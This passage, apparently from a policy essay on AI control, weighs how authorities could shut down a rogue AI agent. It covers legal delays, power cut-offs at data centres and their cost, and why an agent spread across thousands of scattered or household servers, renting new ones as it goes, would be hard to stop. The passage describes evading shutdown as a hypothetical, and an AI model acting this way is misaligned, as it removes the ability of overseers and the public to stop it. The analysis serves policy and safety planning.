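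A limit on concentration could also shorten the legal delay. As a condition of registration, a government could require every large data centre to install switches for all three and to use them within minutes of an official order, which the owner could challenge in court afterwards. This would deal with the unclear legal authority and the backup power, though somebody would still have to notice the agent first.

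Shutting down a data centre by mistake would be expensive. One with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 servers, and cutting the power to stop a single rogue server would stop the work on all of them. At $2 an hour for each GPU, that is $4.8 million of lost rent a day, besides the harm to customers who depend on the service. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies are very reluctant to turn off their sources of revenue and have found reasons to dismiss earlier warning signs. Officials would probably hesitate too. Switching off individual racks would be an easier decision, but officials would need the operator's help and a good idea of which servers the agent is using.

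If the same 2,125 servers were each in a different office or basement, a power cut would be almost useless. Utilities wouldn't notice single servers, and every address would need its own investigation and perhaps a court order. To stop copies on household devices, officials would have to cut power to people's homes. A team that disconnected 20 servers a day would need more than three months, while the agent kept renting new ones. Even if the authorities found 95% of the servers on the first day, the remaining 106 could run about 7,400 agents.
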